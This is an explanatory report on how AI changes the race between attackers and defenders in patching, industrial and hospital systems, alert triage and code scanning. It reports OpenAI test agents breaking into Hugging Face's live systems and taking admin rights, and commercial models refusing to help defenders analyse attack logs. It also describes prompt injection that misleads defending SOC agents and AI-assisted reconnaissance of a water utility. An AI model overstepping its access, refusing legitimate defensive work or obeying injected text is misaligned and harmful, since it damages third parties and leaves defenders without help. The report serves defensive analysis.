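Cooldowns also delay real security fixes. In *On Dependency Cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) objects that teams often can't wait for these fixes, and doubts that cooldowns are effective at all. In the half-life example, a seven-day cooldown would leave every machine exposed to an attack on day 5, however quickly the team patched once the cooldown ended.

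*Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Willison, 2026) notes that some tools let teams exempt packages they trust from the waiting period for new releases. A team could also exempt urgent security fixes, but an attacker can label a malicious version as one. Someone would have to read the changed code to check whether it closes a flaw, and AI can help with that.

Waiting seven days before installing an update would have stopped most of the attacks Woodruff studied, but the same wait after July's WordPress patch would have left a site unpatched for five days after large-scale probing began.

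## Old and industrial systems that cannot be patched

In Qualys's 2025 data, 9% of the cases were still open after a year, although attackers had already used every one of those flaws. Some machines stay unpatched for much longer, and some will never get a patch. Many of these are *operational technology* (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment in power stations, waterworks and factories. Others are medical devices, like the invented hospital's ten-year-old scanner.

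Even an AI that could write a perfect patch in a minute might not shorten D for these machines at all. Their owners have to rely partly on other protections, such as cutting a machine off from the network, and AI speeds up some of these much more than others.

### Why the patch never arrives

Some devices no longer get patches because the maker has closed or ended support. Hardware often stays in use after support for its software ends. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years. A scanner bought in 2012 may still run Windows 7, for which Microsoft ended regular support in 2020. AI could help if it could write the patches the maker no longer provides.

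In other cases a patch exists, but installing it means stopping the equipment or certifying it again. A controller that keeps a chemical reactor cool can't restart while the reactor is running. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) points out that a wrong patch to a medical device could harm patients, that most hospitals don't connect their devices directly to the internet, and that someone with an implant may have to visit a clinic for the update. Even if the patch were written faster, it would still have to wait for the shutdown or the appointment.

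Some devices can't accept a patch. Their program may be permanently written into a chip, or their memory may have no room for a longer program. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that much of the software in internet-connected devices has no security team to update it.

The hardest weaknesses to patch are in a system's design. Modbus, a protocol that industrial machines have used since 1979 to exchange commands and readings, originally had no way to check who sent a command, so anyone who can send a message to a pump's controller can stop the pump. A bug finder has no mistake to correct, because the code does what its designers intended. Newer protocols check the sender, but the controller and every machine that communicates with it have to support them.

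Makers often give owners little help. Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of the industrial-security company's annual report, says that 25% of 2025 advisories offered neither a patch nor any other way to reduce the risk. CISA published 508 advisories on industrial control systems in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026).

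Most of these flaws are not urgent. Dragos judged that 3% needed immediate action, 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection, and 27% weren't worth fixing. EmberOT, another security company, found confirmed use in real attacks for only 29 of the 2,203 flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025. But those figures come from a time when attacking an unusual controller usually took a specialist. If AI makes such attacks easy, some of the other 2,174 flaws may become worth an attacker's effort.

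Hospitals are slow even when they can patch. Patching software in healthcare takes 491 days on average, according to Jen Roberts, an official at ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*, gives the same number for critical updates to hospital equipment and reports that 53% of the equipment has critical flaws. Healthcare software and hospital equipment differ, so the 491 days is best read as a rough sign that the delay exceeds a year.

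### One plant from advisory to installed fix

Suppose a chemical plant stops once a year for maintenance. On day 0, the maker of its controllers publishes an advisory and a patch for a flaw that lets anyone on the plant's network replace a controller's program. The next shutdown is on day 220.

The plant's staff must first find out which of their 300 controllers have the flaw, which may mean opening cabinets and reading labels. The engineering firm that set up the control system then checks that the patched controllers will still run the plant's own program. Technicians try the patch on a spare controller. Some of the controllers stop the reactor in an emergency, so a safety engineer must confirm that they will still do so in time. The staff then wait for the shutdown to install the patch. The plant and the numbers below are invented.

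| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the affected controllers | 5 days | 1 day |
| Check the patch against the plant's program | 35 days | 15 days |
| Test it on a spare controller | 20 days | 5 days |
| Review the safety functions | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait for the shutdown | 130 days | 184 days |
| **Total (D)** | **220 days** | **220 days** |

AI cuts the preparation from 90 days to 36, but the plant still installs the patch on the same day as before because it has to wait for its scheduled shutdown. If that shutdown had been due on day 60, AI would have let the plant install the patch then instead of a year later, on day 425.

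If patches come out at random times of year, the 54 days that AI saves will let about 15% of them make a shutdown they would otherwise have missed, and will make no difference to the rest. The average D falls from about 273 days to 219. That helps, but attackers are improving quickly too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks become nearly six times as long between one annual shutdown and the next. Some refineries run for several years without a major shutdown.

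Attackers may also have been using the flaw well before the advisory. In several investigations, Dragos told makers about flaws that attackers were already exploiting, then waited more than 90 days for the makers to disclose them while attacks continued elsewhere.

A plant manager can order an early shutdown if the danger is great enough, but the plant loses production. It is usually cheaper to protect the controllers some other way until the planned shutdown.

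### Separating and filtering

The quickest way to protect the controllers is to put them on their own network and allow traffic in only through a guarded connection. This keeps an attacker's commands from reaching them, so it protects devices that can't be patched and even those that carry out any command they receive.

In an emergency, a technician can unplug the cable between the plant and the office in a minute. Permanent separation takes longer because the office needs production figures, the controller's maker may need remote access for repairs, and somebody has to find all such connections before deciding which to keep.

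Many sites separate their office and industrial networks poorly. Dragos found poor separation in 81% of its assessments. In 73% of all the incidents it has investigated, attackers had compromised the login details for a remote-access system or for a *jump host*, a computer that staff use to get from one network to the other. Organisations that hire Dragos aren't a random sample, but it would be surprising if all the others separated their networks well.

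AI can shorten the planning by reading firewall settings and traffic records, listing the connections and drafting stricter rules. But it may not flag that a connection that carried no traffic all month is essential during the annual shutdown. Technicians still have to install the equipment and be ready to reverse the change if production stops.

A filter in front of a device can provide some of the protection a patch would, a method called *virtual patching*. If a controller crashes whenever it receives a message longer than 256 characters, a filter that drops longer messages prevents the crash without changing the controller. The hospital could have used the same method to drop images with a false size before they reached the scan viewer.

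AI probably saves the most time in virtual patching. A model that can work out a flaw from an advisory can also draft a rule that blocks the attack and generate thousands of messages to test the rule, within hours. Schneier imagines AI systems that continuously inspect traffic and stop attacks before they reach old software, although he thinks this would be less valuable than repairing the software.

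The filter has to be in the right place already, because adding one to a working control network may require a shutdown. It can also miss other messages that trigger the same flaw, or block legitimate ones. Blocking an operator's command to close a valve could be dangerous.

When a protocol doesn't check who sent a command, a filter can block commands from anywhere except the engineers' workstation. But an attacker who takes over that workstation can still send any command the engineers could. Dragos reports that AZURITE, a group it tracks, targets engineering workstations.

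### Repairing, copying and replacing

If a controller's maker has closed, the source code, the human-readable version of the controller's program, has often been lost too. That leaves the machine code, the version the processor runs. To repair it, someone has to work out what the instructions do, find the faulty ones and replace them without disturbing the rest.

AI can help with all of this, but there is little evidence that it can do the whole job reliably. In 1Password's trial, only 26% of AI patches for difficult flaws were clean, even though the models had the source code. Schneier also expects patching to be harder for AI when it works from outside the software's development process.

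Even a correct patch may be impossible to install. Many devices load only software that carries the maker's digital signature, so they would reject a patch that a hospital wrote itself. Schneier notes that software sellers currently control when patches come out. Letting customers write their own patches would raise questions about compatibility and liability that AI can't settle.

Engineers can test a repair or an ordinary patch on a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of a device or a whole site. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) suggests that America's national laboratories provide twins of control systems so that developers can test AI defences without risking real production. In the invented plant, a twin could shorten the compatibility tests and the safety review. AI could help build the twin from manuals and recorded measurements.

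A digital twin contains only what somebody has documented or measured. If an electrician rewired a pump in 2009 and never updated the drawings, a patch might work in the simulation and fail in the plant. The twin also doesn't bring forward the shutdown needed to install the patch.

Replacing a controller can remove every obstacle to patching, provided the new one is supported by its maker, accepts updates and checks who is sending commands. Replacement is usually the slowest option, because the owner has to find the money, order the equipment, convert the old control program, wait for a shutdown, rewire the cabinet and test everything connected to it. AI could speed up converting the program and writing the tests, but most of the remaining work needs electricians and a shut-down plant.

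If a company replaces 5% of its controllers each year, each one lasts 20 years. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up with closed ones. In that time, the company would replace only 2% to 3% of its controllers.

### UPGRADE and hospital equipment

ARPA-H is funding an attempt to automate several of these methods in hospitals. It launched the program, Universal Patching and Remediation for Autonomous Defense (UPGRADE), in May 2024 with more than $50 million, according to *HHS agency unveils programme to boost US hospitals' cybersecurity* (Sharma, 2024).

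ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* divides the work into four parts: a platform that hospital technicians would use to manage fixes, a set of detailed digital twins of hospital equipment, methods for finding flaws automatically, and methods for developing defences against them. The programme's manager, Andrew Carney, describes the twin in Healthcare Brew's *a pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024) as a place to test many possible changes to a network before making one.

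Ten teams share an initial commitment of up to $43 million, according to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. The security company Trail of Bits plans to have AI create and check several different fixes for each flaw. Aarno Labs wants to generate fixes automatically and prove mathematically that they work. Northeastern University has a budget of up to $19 million to build twins of whole hospitals, with thousands of devices from infusion pumps to scanners.

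Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical scanners, is trying to address hospitals' reluctance to take equipment offline. Hodson reports that clinical staff often delay updates because they fear disruption. The company's project will simulate how patients and staff move through a hospital to work out which flaws to fix first and when the hospital can best spare each machine. This may save more time than writing patches faster when a patch already exists but the radiology department won't stop scanning to install it.

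ARPA-H's director says the aim is for hospitals to secure vulnerable equipment "in days instead of months". The programme is still far from showing that they can. Its closest thing to a public result is a hackathon in which the ten teams connected their tools and worked on problems based on real hospitals. Galois, a company that took part, called it an "early look" and gave no measurements.

The programme started slowly partly because contracts took time to arrange. Georgia Tech (2025) announced its award of up to $12 million in December 2025 and planned to begin work the following month, about 20 months after the programme's launch. The Siemens team announced the agreement for its first phase in June 2026. In 20 months, open-weight models can far surpass the best closed models that were available at launch.

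Better tools also won't settle who is responsible for using them. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* gives the example of a former employee who gets into a radiology machine remotely. The maker could blame the hospital for failing to control access, and the hospital could blame the maker for allowing so much remote access. If UPGRADE produces a fix that the maker didn't write, the maker and the hospital will also have to agree on who is responsible if the machine fails.

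### Whether these systems put a ceiling on defence

Old equipment may limit how much AI can help defenders. However good AI becomes, a plant can't install a patch before its next shutdown or fix an unpatchable controller before a replacement arrives. Attackers don't have to wait for either. Once the defenders' time (D) reaches this minimum, better shared AI can still shorten the attackers' time (A), which widens the gap.

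Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that many operators are short of money and staff, and that testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt services people depend on. These constraints make it hard to shorten the minimum time needed to secure the systems. Industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt it. Defenders therefore have less reason to hope that an attacker will need several attempts and do no harm until one succeeds.

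But D runs until protection is in place, and a patch is only one kind of protection. If the invented plant separates its controllers from the office network on day 10, an attacker on the internet can't reach them on day 20, even though the flaw stays unpatched until day 220. A good filter could have a similar effect. The ceiling therefore applies to patching much more than to defence as a whole.

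Some protections don't involve software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, even if an attacker controls every computer in the plant. Operators can also run some equipment by hand. When hackers cut power in parts of Ukraine in 2015, crews went to the substations and restored it manually within hours.

Ee and Kraprayoon write that a power grid with good fail-safes might recover in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. A long D does less harm to a utility that can recover quickly.

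Hospitals also have a form of manual fallback. ARPA-H's *Modern Cyber Defenses* describes a drill with CRASHCART, a kit for restoring basic computer services after an attack. Staff used it to set up a working network for a 20-bed emergency department in just under 34 minutes. Such a network could keep patients moving through the department while technicians repair the main systems, but it wouldn't restore a scanner that an attacker had disabled.

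Manual operation also has limits. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Modern plants often have too few people to read every gauge and turn every valve. Dragos describes ransomware attacks that left the machinery undamaged but encrypted the servers operators used to monitor and control it. Dragos found that when ransomware reached industrial networks, the attackers stayed there for an average of 42 days.

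IT Nerd took the SANS figure from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group. The report cites the survey and makes 18 recommendations based on discussions with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and security. The group wants resilience to become a central aim of American AI security policy. Its members would benefit from more spending on industrial security, but the emphasis on resilience makes sense if many controllers will stay vulnerable for years. A plant that can run by hand for two weeks is safer against both the flaws it can't patch and those nobody has found yet.

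A site can still have defences when its equipment can't be patched. But too many sites have weak network separation and can't run by hand for long, so being unable to patch matters more than it needs to.

### Whether attackers still need to know the plant

Another reason to doubt the ceiling is that physical damage usually takes more than access. Opening a random valve may only trigger an alarm. To cause a dangerous build-up of pressure, attackers have to know which valve matters, what the operators will see and which safety device will intervene. Two plants can also use identical controllers for different things. Security specialists cited in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that the expertise and effort needed to attack OT have often discouraged hackers, and that AI is lowering this barrier.

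Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations in Mexico, including a water utility that serves Monterrey. In January 2026, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office to industrial equipment and identified it as important, although nobody had told it to look for one.

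Claude then studied the manufacturer's manuals, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the industrial network. Dragos concluded that the AI had added no new methods for attacking OT but had made the equipment easier to find. An attacker with no apparent knowledge of industrial systems had found a route towards them within hours.

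In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* later reported that the model had completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Such simulations are weak evidence of how the model would perform against defended networks.

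The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. According to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), the models met every objective in eight scenarios and needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the industrial controls. They moved equipment and adapted when something blocked them. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn an unfamiliar industrial system during an attack. But a laboratory is much smaller than a refinery, and moving a machine is easier than defeating the safeguards that stop it from destroying itself.

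The security company Frenos tested planning instead. Ten models made a total of 2,520 attempts to plan attacks on industrial targets, using information from Frenos that a real attacker would have had to collect. Sabin reports that three models produced successful plans about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded 18% to 32% of the time. The best open-weight model reached 36%. Nobody carried out the plans, and outsiders can't check the ranking because Frenos didn't name the models.

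In August, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were already using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens S7 controllers and for what they did once inside. These controllers are common in water and energy. *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes the targets as exposed, so plants could have avoided many of these attacks by keeping the controllers off the internet. Two weeks later, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported on tests in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers of the kind water utilities use.

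The evidence suggests that attackers no longer need years of experience with industrial equipment. They still need facts about the particular plant that public manuals don't contain. But many of those facts are in files on the plant's own computers, and AI can read stolen files quickly.

### Volt Typhoon

Some attackers collect those files years in advance. Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. Ee and Kraprayoon note that it entered a wide range of critical networks through flaws in Fortinet, Ivanti and Cisco appliances, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. In February 2024, CISA and its partner agencies said the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis.

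Dragos tracks an overlapping group as VOLTZITE. In 2025, this group used engineers' workstations to copy configuration files and alarm data, and investigated what would make industrial processes stop. Another group, SYLVANITE, helped it get in. SYLVANITE breaks into networks through newly disclosed flaws before most organisations have patched them, then hands over the access. Dragos found SYLVANITE while investigating incidents at American electricity and water utilities, according to SecurityBrief US.

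Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that several state-aligned groups, not only VOLTZITE, moved in 2025 from simply holding access to learning how the equipment works. They identified engineering workstations and collected enough information to interfere with physical processes.

This early work can remove the slow stage from A in the formula. Suppose attackers need 300 days to learn how the invented plant operates and 10 days to prepare an attack. If they start on day 0 without AI, A is 310 days, and the plant can install its patch at the shutdown on day 220, before the attack is ready. If they copied the plant's files two years earlier, only the 10 days of preparation remain, and a new model may cut those to one.

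Giving the plant the same model on day 0, or even six months earlier, doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Installing the patch doesn't either, and a filter at the edge of the network won't stop commands from a workstation behind it. Someone has to notice the intruder before they can remove them, and Dragos found adequate monitoring of the industrial network in only 46% of its assessments.

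## Detecting and stopping attacks while a flaw is open

Attackers usually want more than access to one machine. In the invented hospital case, they get in through the scan viewer on day 22, but the patient records are on another server. To steal the records, they have to find a password, log in to that server and copy the files out, and each step can leave a trace. If the hospital notices the intruders and cuts them off that evening, it avoids most of the harm, even though the flaw stays open until the hospital installs the patch on day 50.

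Detection can also catch attackers who use a flaw nobody else knows about, because copying records leaves similar traces however the attackers got in. Detection helps much less when the attacker's first step does the damage, as when a single message crashes a controller.

### From a recorded event to a blocked intruder

Computers record events such as logins, program starts and network connections, and many organisations also install a monitoring program on each machine. AI can analyse only what was recorded, and routers and similar devices at the edge of a network often can't run monitoring programs. Malware called BRICKSTORM has stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, according to Kutscher. Organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of the break-in may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

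Detection software compares the events with rules, or with what is normal for that machine, and raises an alert if something looks suspicious, such as a scan viewer suddenly reading password files. AI can draft new rules from an advisory and connect weak signals from several systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends connecting signals this way instead of judging each alert alone.

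An analyst then investigates the alert by looking up the machine, its user and the addresses it contacted. Two researchers worked as analysts in a university's security team for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another, and only a small fraction of the time deciding whether the alert was real. AI is well suited to the copying and searching.

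If the attack is real, the team contains it by disconnecting the machine, disabling an account or blocking an address. Software can do any of these in seconds if it has permission to act without human approval.

### How much time defenders have

The median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers, each of which had a median of 122 days. But organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody found.

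Some criminals leave defenders much less time. One group often breaks in and then passes the access to another, which may encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. The median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

A change in how criminals work together explains much of that fall. The first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the break-in, where it used to look for a buyer afterwards. Help Net Security adds that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. The attack isn't complete after 22 seconds, because the second group usually still has to explore the network before it can do serious damage. But a security team that leaves a routine malware alert until the afternoon can no longer assume that nobody more dangerous will arrive before then.

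### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a hospital group records a million events a day, 10 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average day, it raises about 10 real alerts and 1,000 false ones. Only about one alert in 100 is real, because harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one.

At ten minutes per alert, checking all 1,010 would take 168 hours of work a day, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A team of five could check about 240. If it chose them at random, it would see only two or three of the ten real alerts.

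AI can do the first check of alerts, called *triage*, and pass on only those that look real. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI investigator kept 97.1% of real alerts and rejected 73.4% of false ones. The paper gives rates of 85–90% and 70–80%, respectively, for human analysts working under time pressure. The AI was no better than people at rejecting false alarms, but it missed fewer attacks and could check every alert.

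In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a set of 1,247 alerts and let it search the surrounding records. They tried five common designs for organising the model's work, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Often the model searched for related activity, found none and dismissed the alert. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking the model to check its own answer made the results worse. In one design, the check corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

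The researchers then built a system in which a second AI agent challenges the first's conclusion and a third decides between them. The system needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

The table applies these error rates to the hospital group's alerts.

| First check | Alerts left for people per day | Real alerts among them | Time to check them |
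|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 9.9 | 168 hours |
| AI investigator in *SIR-Bench* | 276 | 9.6 | 46 hours |
| Best of the five common designs | 7 | 5.9 | 1 hour |
| System with a challenger and a judge | 21 | 9.6 | 4 hours |

The design in the third row leaves an overworked team only seven alerts, but it discarded four real attacks. The results in the last row are probably too optimistic, because all the alerts came from one recorded scenario, 220 of the 225 attack alerts were from noisy scans of a web server, and the researchers designed the new system after studying failures on the same alerts. A careful intruder who logs in with a stolen password would be harder to spot than those scans.

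The comparison is still relevant to shared access because the five common designs and the new one all used the same model. Tsegai and colleagues also got nearly the same accuracy when they used the new design with a small open-weight model. For this task, how a security team sets up its AI may matter more than whether it has the newest model.

Easier triage would also let teams use more sensitive detectors. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of events would produce about 10,000 false alerts a day, far too many for people to read. At the new system's error rate, only about 120 of them would reach an analyst.

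### Studies of security teams using AI

Controlled trials also show large gains, though some depend on trusting the AI to close alerts on its own. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts sorted suspicious emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious placed first. A third got the emails in the same order but didn't know that AI had arranged them.

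Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without AI. This applies when nobody reads the emails the AI has cleared and the AI makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in the original sample. When the AI was less accurate and there were more malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the tool.

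Most of the gain came from giving people fewer harmless emails to read. Bono also changed some of the AI's verdicts to wrong ones to see how analysts handled errors. When the AI's verdict wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without AI. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing people the emails the AI has cleared. That is reasonable for a very accurate AI, but then no person would check an attack that the AI had cleared by mistake.

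*ContextBuddy* (2025), a smaller controlled study, tested AI advice on intrusion alerts. People who received advice a single time classified 86.5% of alerts correctly, compared with 65.4% for those without help, and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. Repeated advice did not improve accuracy.

In Banstola and colleagues' study, a university team used AI on real alerts. The AI looked up the evidence and drafted a report, and an analyst made the decision. Over the last months of the 14-month study, six analysts used it on 108 alerts. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. The most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, although that figure relies on their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

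Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the AI lacked. The AI was unsure about 15 alerts for a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed them as harmless because they knew students often ran such services on the campus network. Analysts hardly used the AI until it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which let them check its evidence without repeating the searches.

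*From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites similar savings elsewhere, with work done 22–26% faster in a randomised trial and incidents resolved in roughly 30% less time in live operations. In the same trial, however, experts were about 26% slower with AI on one response task. None of these studies measured whether intruders did less damage. Cutting resolution time by 30% turns a ten-hour incident into a seven-hour one, which may still be too slow if the attackers are also using AI.

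### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On Saturday 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a malicious dataset to break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that they gained administrator rights over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July, after about two and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

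Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with spotting the attack by connecting signals that might have looked like noise individually. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI was slower to understand what had happened, realising only on 20 July that its own agents had been responsible.

The intruders were inside Hugging Face's systems for most of a weekend, even though the defenders had AI too. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some of the delay came from waiting for a person to respond.

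Hugging Face also had trouble using the best models. It first sent the attack records to commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. The attacking agents were not blocked in this way, so nominally equal access didn't give the defenders an equally useful tool when they needed it.

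### Letting AI disconnect machines

Automatic containment would remove the wait for a person, but it can shut down machines that are not under attack. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the loss that disconnecting the machine would prevent, and C the cost of disconnecting it by mistake. Disconnecting it is worthwhile on average if

**p × L > (1 − p) × C**

Before triage, about 1% of the hospital group's alerts are real, so automatic containment is reasonable only if L is at least 99 times C. After triage by the system with a challenger and a judge, about 45% are real, and L only has to be about 1.2 times C. Better triage therefore makes automatic containment reasonable for many more machines. C is small for an office laptop, because its user can manage without it for twenty minutes, but much larger for the server that stores every scan, because containing it by mistake could close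 the radiology department.

AI agents haven't yet shown they can be trusted with the second kind of machine. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models control of the defence in 40 simulated incidents each. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often disconnected or blocked something harmless too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong action in 45% of incidents and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%. GPT-5.2 usually acted at about the fourth of 15 steps, before it had gathered enough evidence. Claude waited until about the eleventh but took no containment action in more than a third of incidents. Newer models may have better judgement, but the test shows that a model can recognise an attack without responding to it sensibly.

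Attackers can also target the defending AI by putting instructions for it in the emails and logs it has to read, a method called *prompt injection*. In Barnes's tests, crude instructions rarely worked, but text that fitted the situation misled the models in 15% to 25% of cases. An attacker might use such text to make a hospital's AI disconnect the hospital's records server. Schneier is unsure whether anyone will ever fully solve this problem.

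The university team avoided wrongful shutdowns by letting its AI read records but change nothing, so a mistake led only to a wasted investigation. But such an AI can't stop an intruder when no staff are on duty. A compromise would be to let the AI disconnect ordinary laptops for a few minutes while it calls a person, and to put the most important servers beyond its control. Attackers could then do little damage by fooling the AI, but they might still reach those servers before the person answered.

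### Whether shared access helps detection most

Better detection can protect organisations sooner than a patch can. A security company can improve a rule or model on its own servers and give it to all its customers the same day, while those customers often take weeks to install a patch.

New attacks don't always need new detection rules. Elastic, which sells detection software, argues that its existing rules covered the kinds of behaviour in the Hugging Face intrusion because the agents followed familiar steps. Elastic has a commercial interest in this claim and made it after the event, and a matching rule helps little if defenders miss its alert among many false ones. Still, defenders can plausibly detect many AI-run attacks by their effects, even when the flaw is new.

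Central updates carry risks, as CrowdStrike's faulty detection update showed. Attackers can also buy the same detection product and use AI to adjust their methods until it raises no alert.

While a flaw is open, simultaneous access probably helps defenders most with detection, at least in organisations that already monitor their machines and can respond at any hour. Many organisations can't do both. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a large group of companies that don't use standard tools such as intrusion detection and still rely on people for urgent steps. A better detection model won't help a hospital that has never installed monitoring software, and it will help only a little if nobody reads the alerts over the weekend.

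## Removing flaws before software is released

If a developer removes a flaw before releasing a program, no attacker can use it and nobody has to install a patch. Even a hospital with no monitoring software is safe from that flaw. This is the strongest long-run argument for giving attackers and defenders the same AI, and it underlies Buterin's example of a superintelligent bug finder. The benefit of removing flaws early depends on how many flaws existing software still contains and how fast developers add new ones.

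### Scanning every change

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes AI tools that scan all changes to the Chrome browser's code once a day. In May 2026, these tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, including a critical one, from reaching users.

Developers change Chrome too fast for scans of the whole program to keep up, so Google also checks the changes. But a small change can make old code dangerous. Suppose an image reader is safe only because another part of the program checks the image size first. If a developer deletes that check as unnecessary, the image reader becomes unsafe even though nobody changed its code. Google's tools therefore also look at how a change affects the rest of the browser.

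Scanning software before release removes only the flaws that current AI can find, and better tools keep finding more. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described searching the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, with his students. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), they found about 300 flaws with older GPT models, about 600 after improving the workflow, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws. If the last search included everything the first one found, fixing the first 300 flaws would have left about 700 of the 1,000 in the kernel.

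Each better model restarts the race between attackers and developers to find flaws in software that people already use. If both sides get the model on the same day, attackers can search last year's release at the same time as its developer, and users still have to install the developer's fixes. Scanning before release gives lasting protection only once better models stop finding many new flaws.

### Why the number of flaws matters

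In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask who gains when attackers and defenders both invest more. They compare defence to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little because attackers go around it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful.

Their model of software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has N flaws, and attackers and defenders each find x of them at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders haven't found:

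**usable flaws = x × (1 − x/N)**

This number rises until each side has found half the flaws, then falls, reaching zero when defenders have found them all. Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. How soon the advantage shifts to defenders depends on N.

Suppose attackers and defenders each independently find 100 flaws in a program. If the program has 200 flaws in all, each flaw the attackers find has a 50% chance of also being found by the defenders, which leaves attackers with 50 usable flaws on average. If it has 10,000, the chance is 1%, which leaves them with 99.

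| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers, 200 in all | Usable by attackers, 10,000 in all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000, or all there are | 0 | 900 |
| 5,000, or all there are | 0 | 2,500 |
| 9,000, or all there are | 0 | 900 |
| 10,000, or all there are | 0 | 0 |

An AI that lets both sides find ten times as many flaws would end these attacks on the small program, but it would give attackers nine times as many usable flaws in the large one as before.

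The pattern holds only if defenders can eventually cover every weak point and covering one stops attacks there. Attackers must also be able to exploit gaps before defenders have closed them all, and have no other way to succeed afterward. Finding a flaw comes close to stopping attacks only before release, when the developer can simply correct the code. The model therefore fits unreleased software much better than the programs in use at a hospital.

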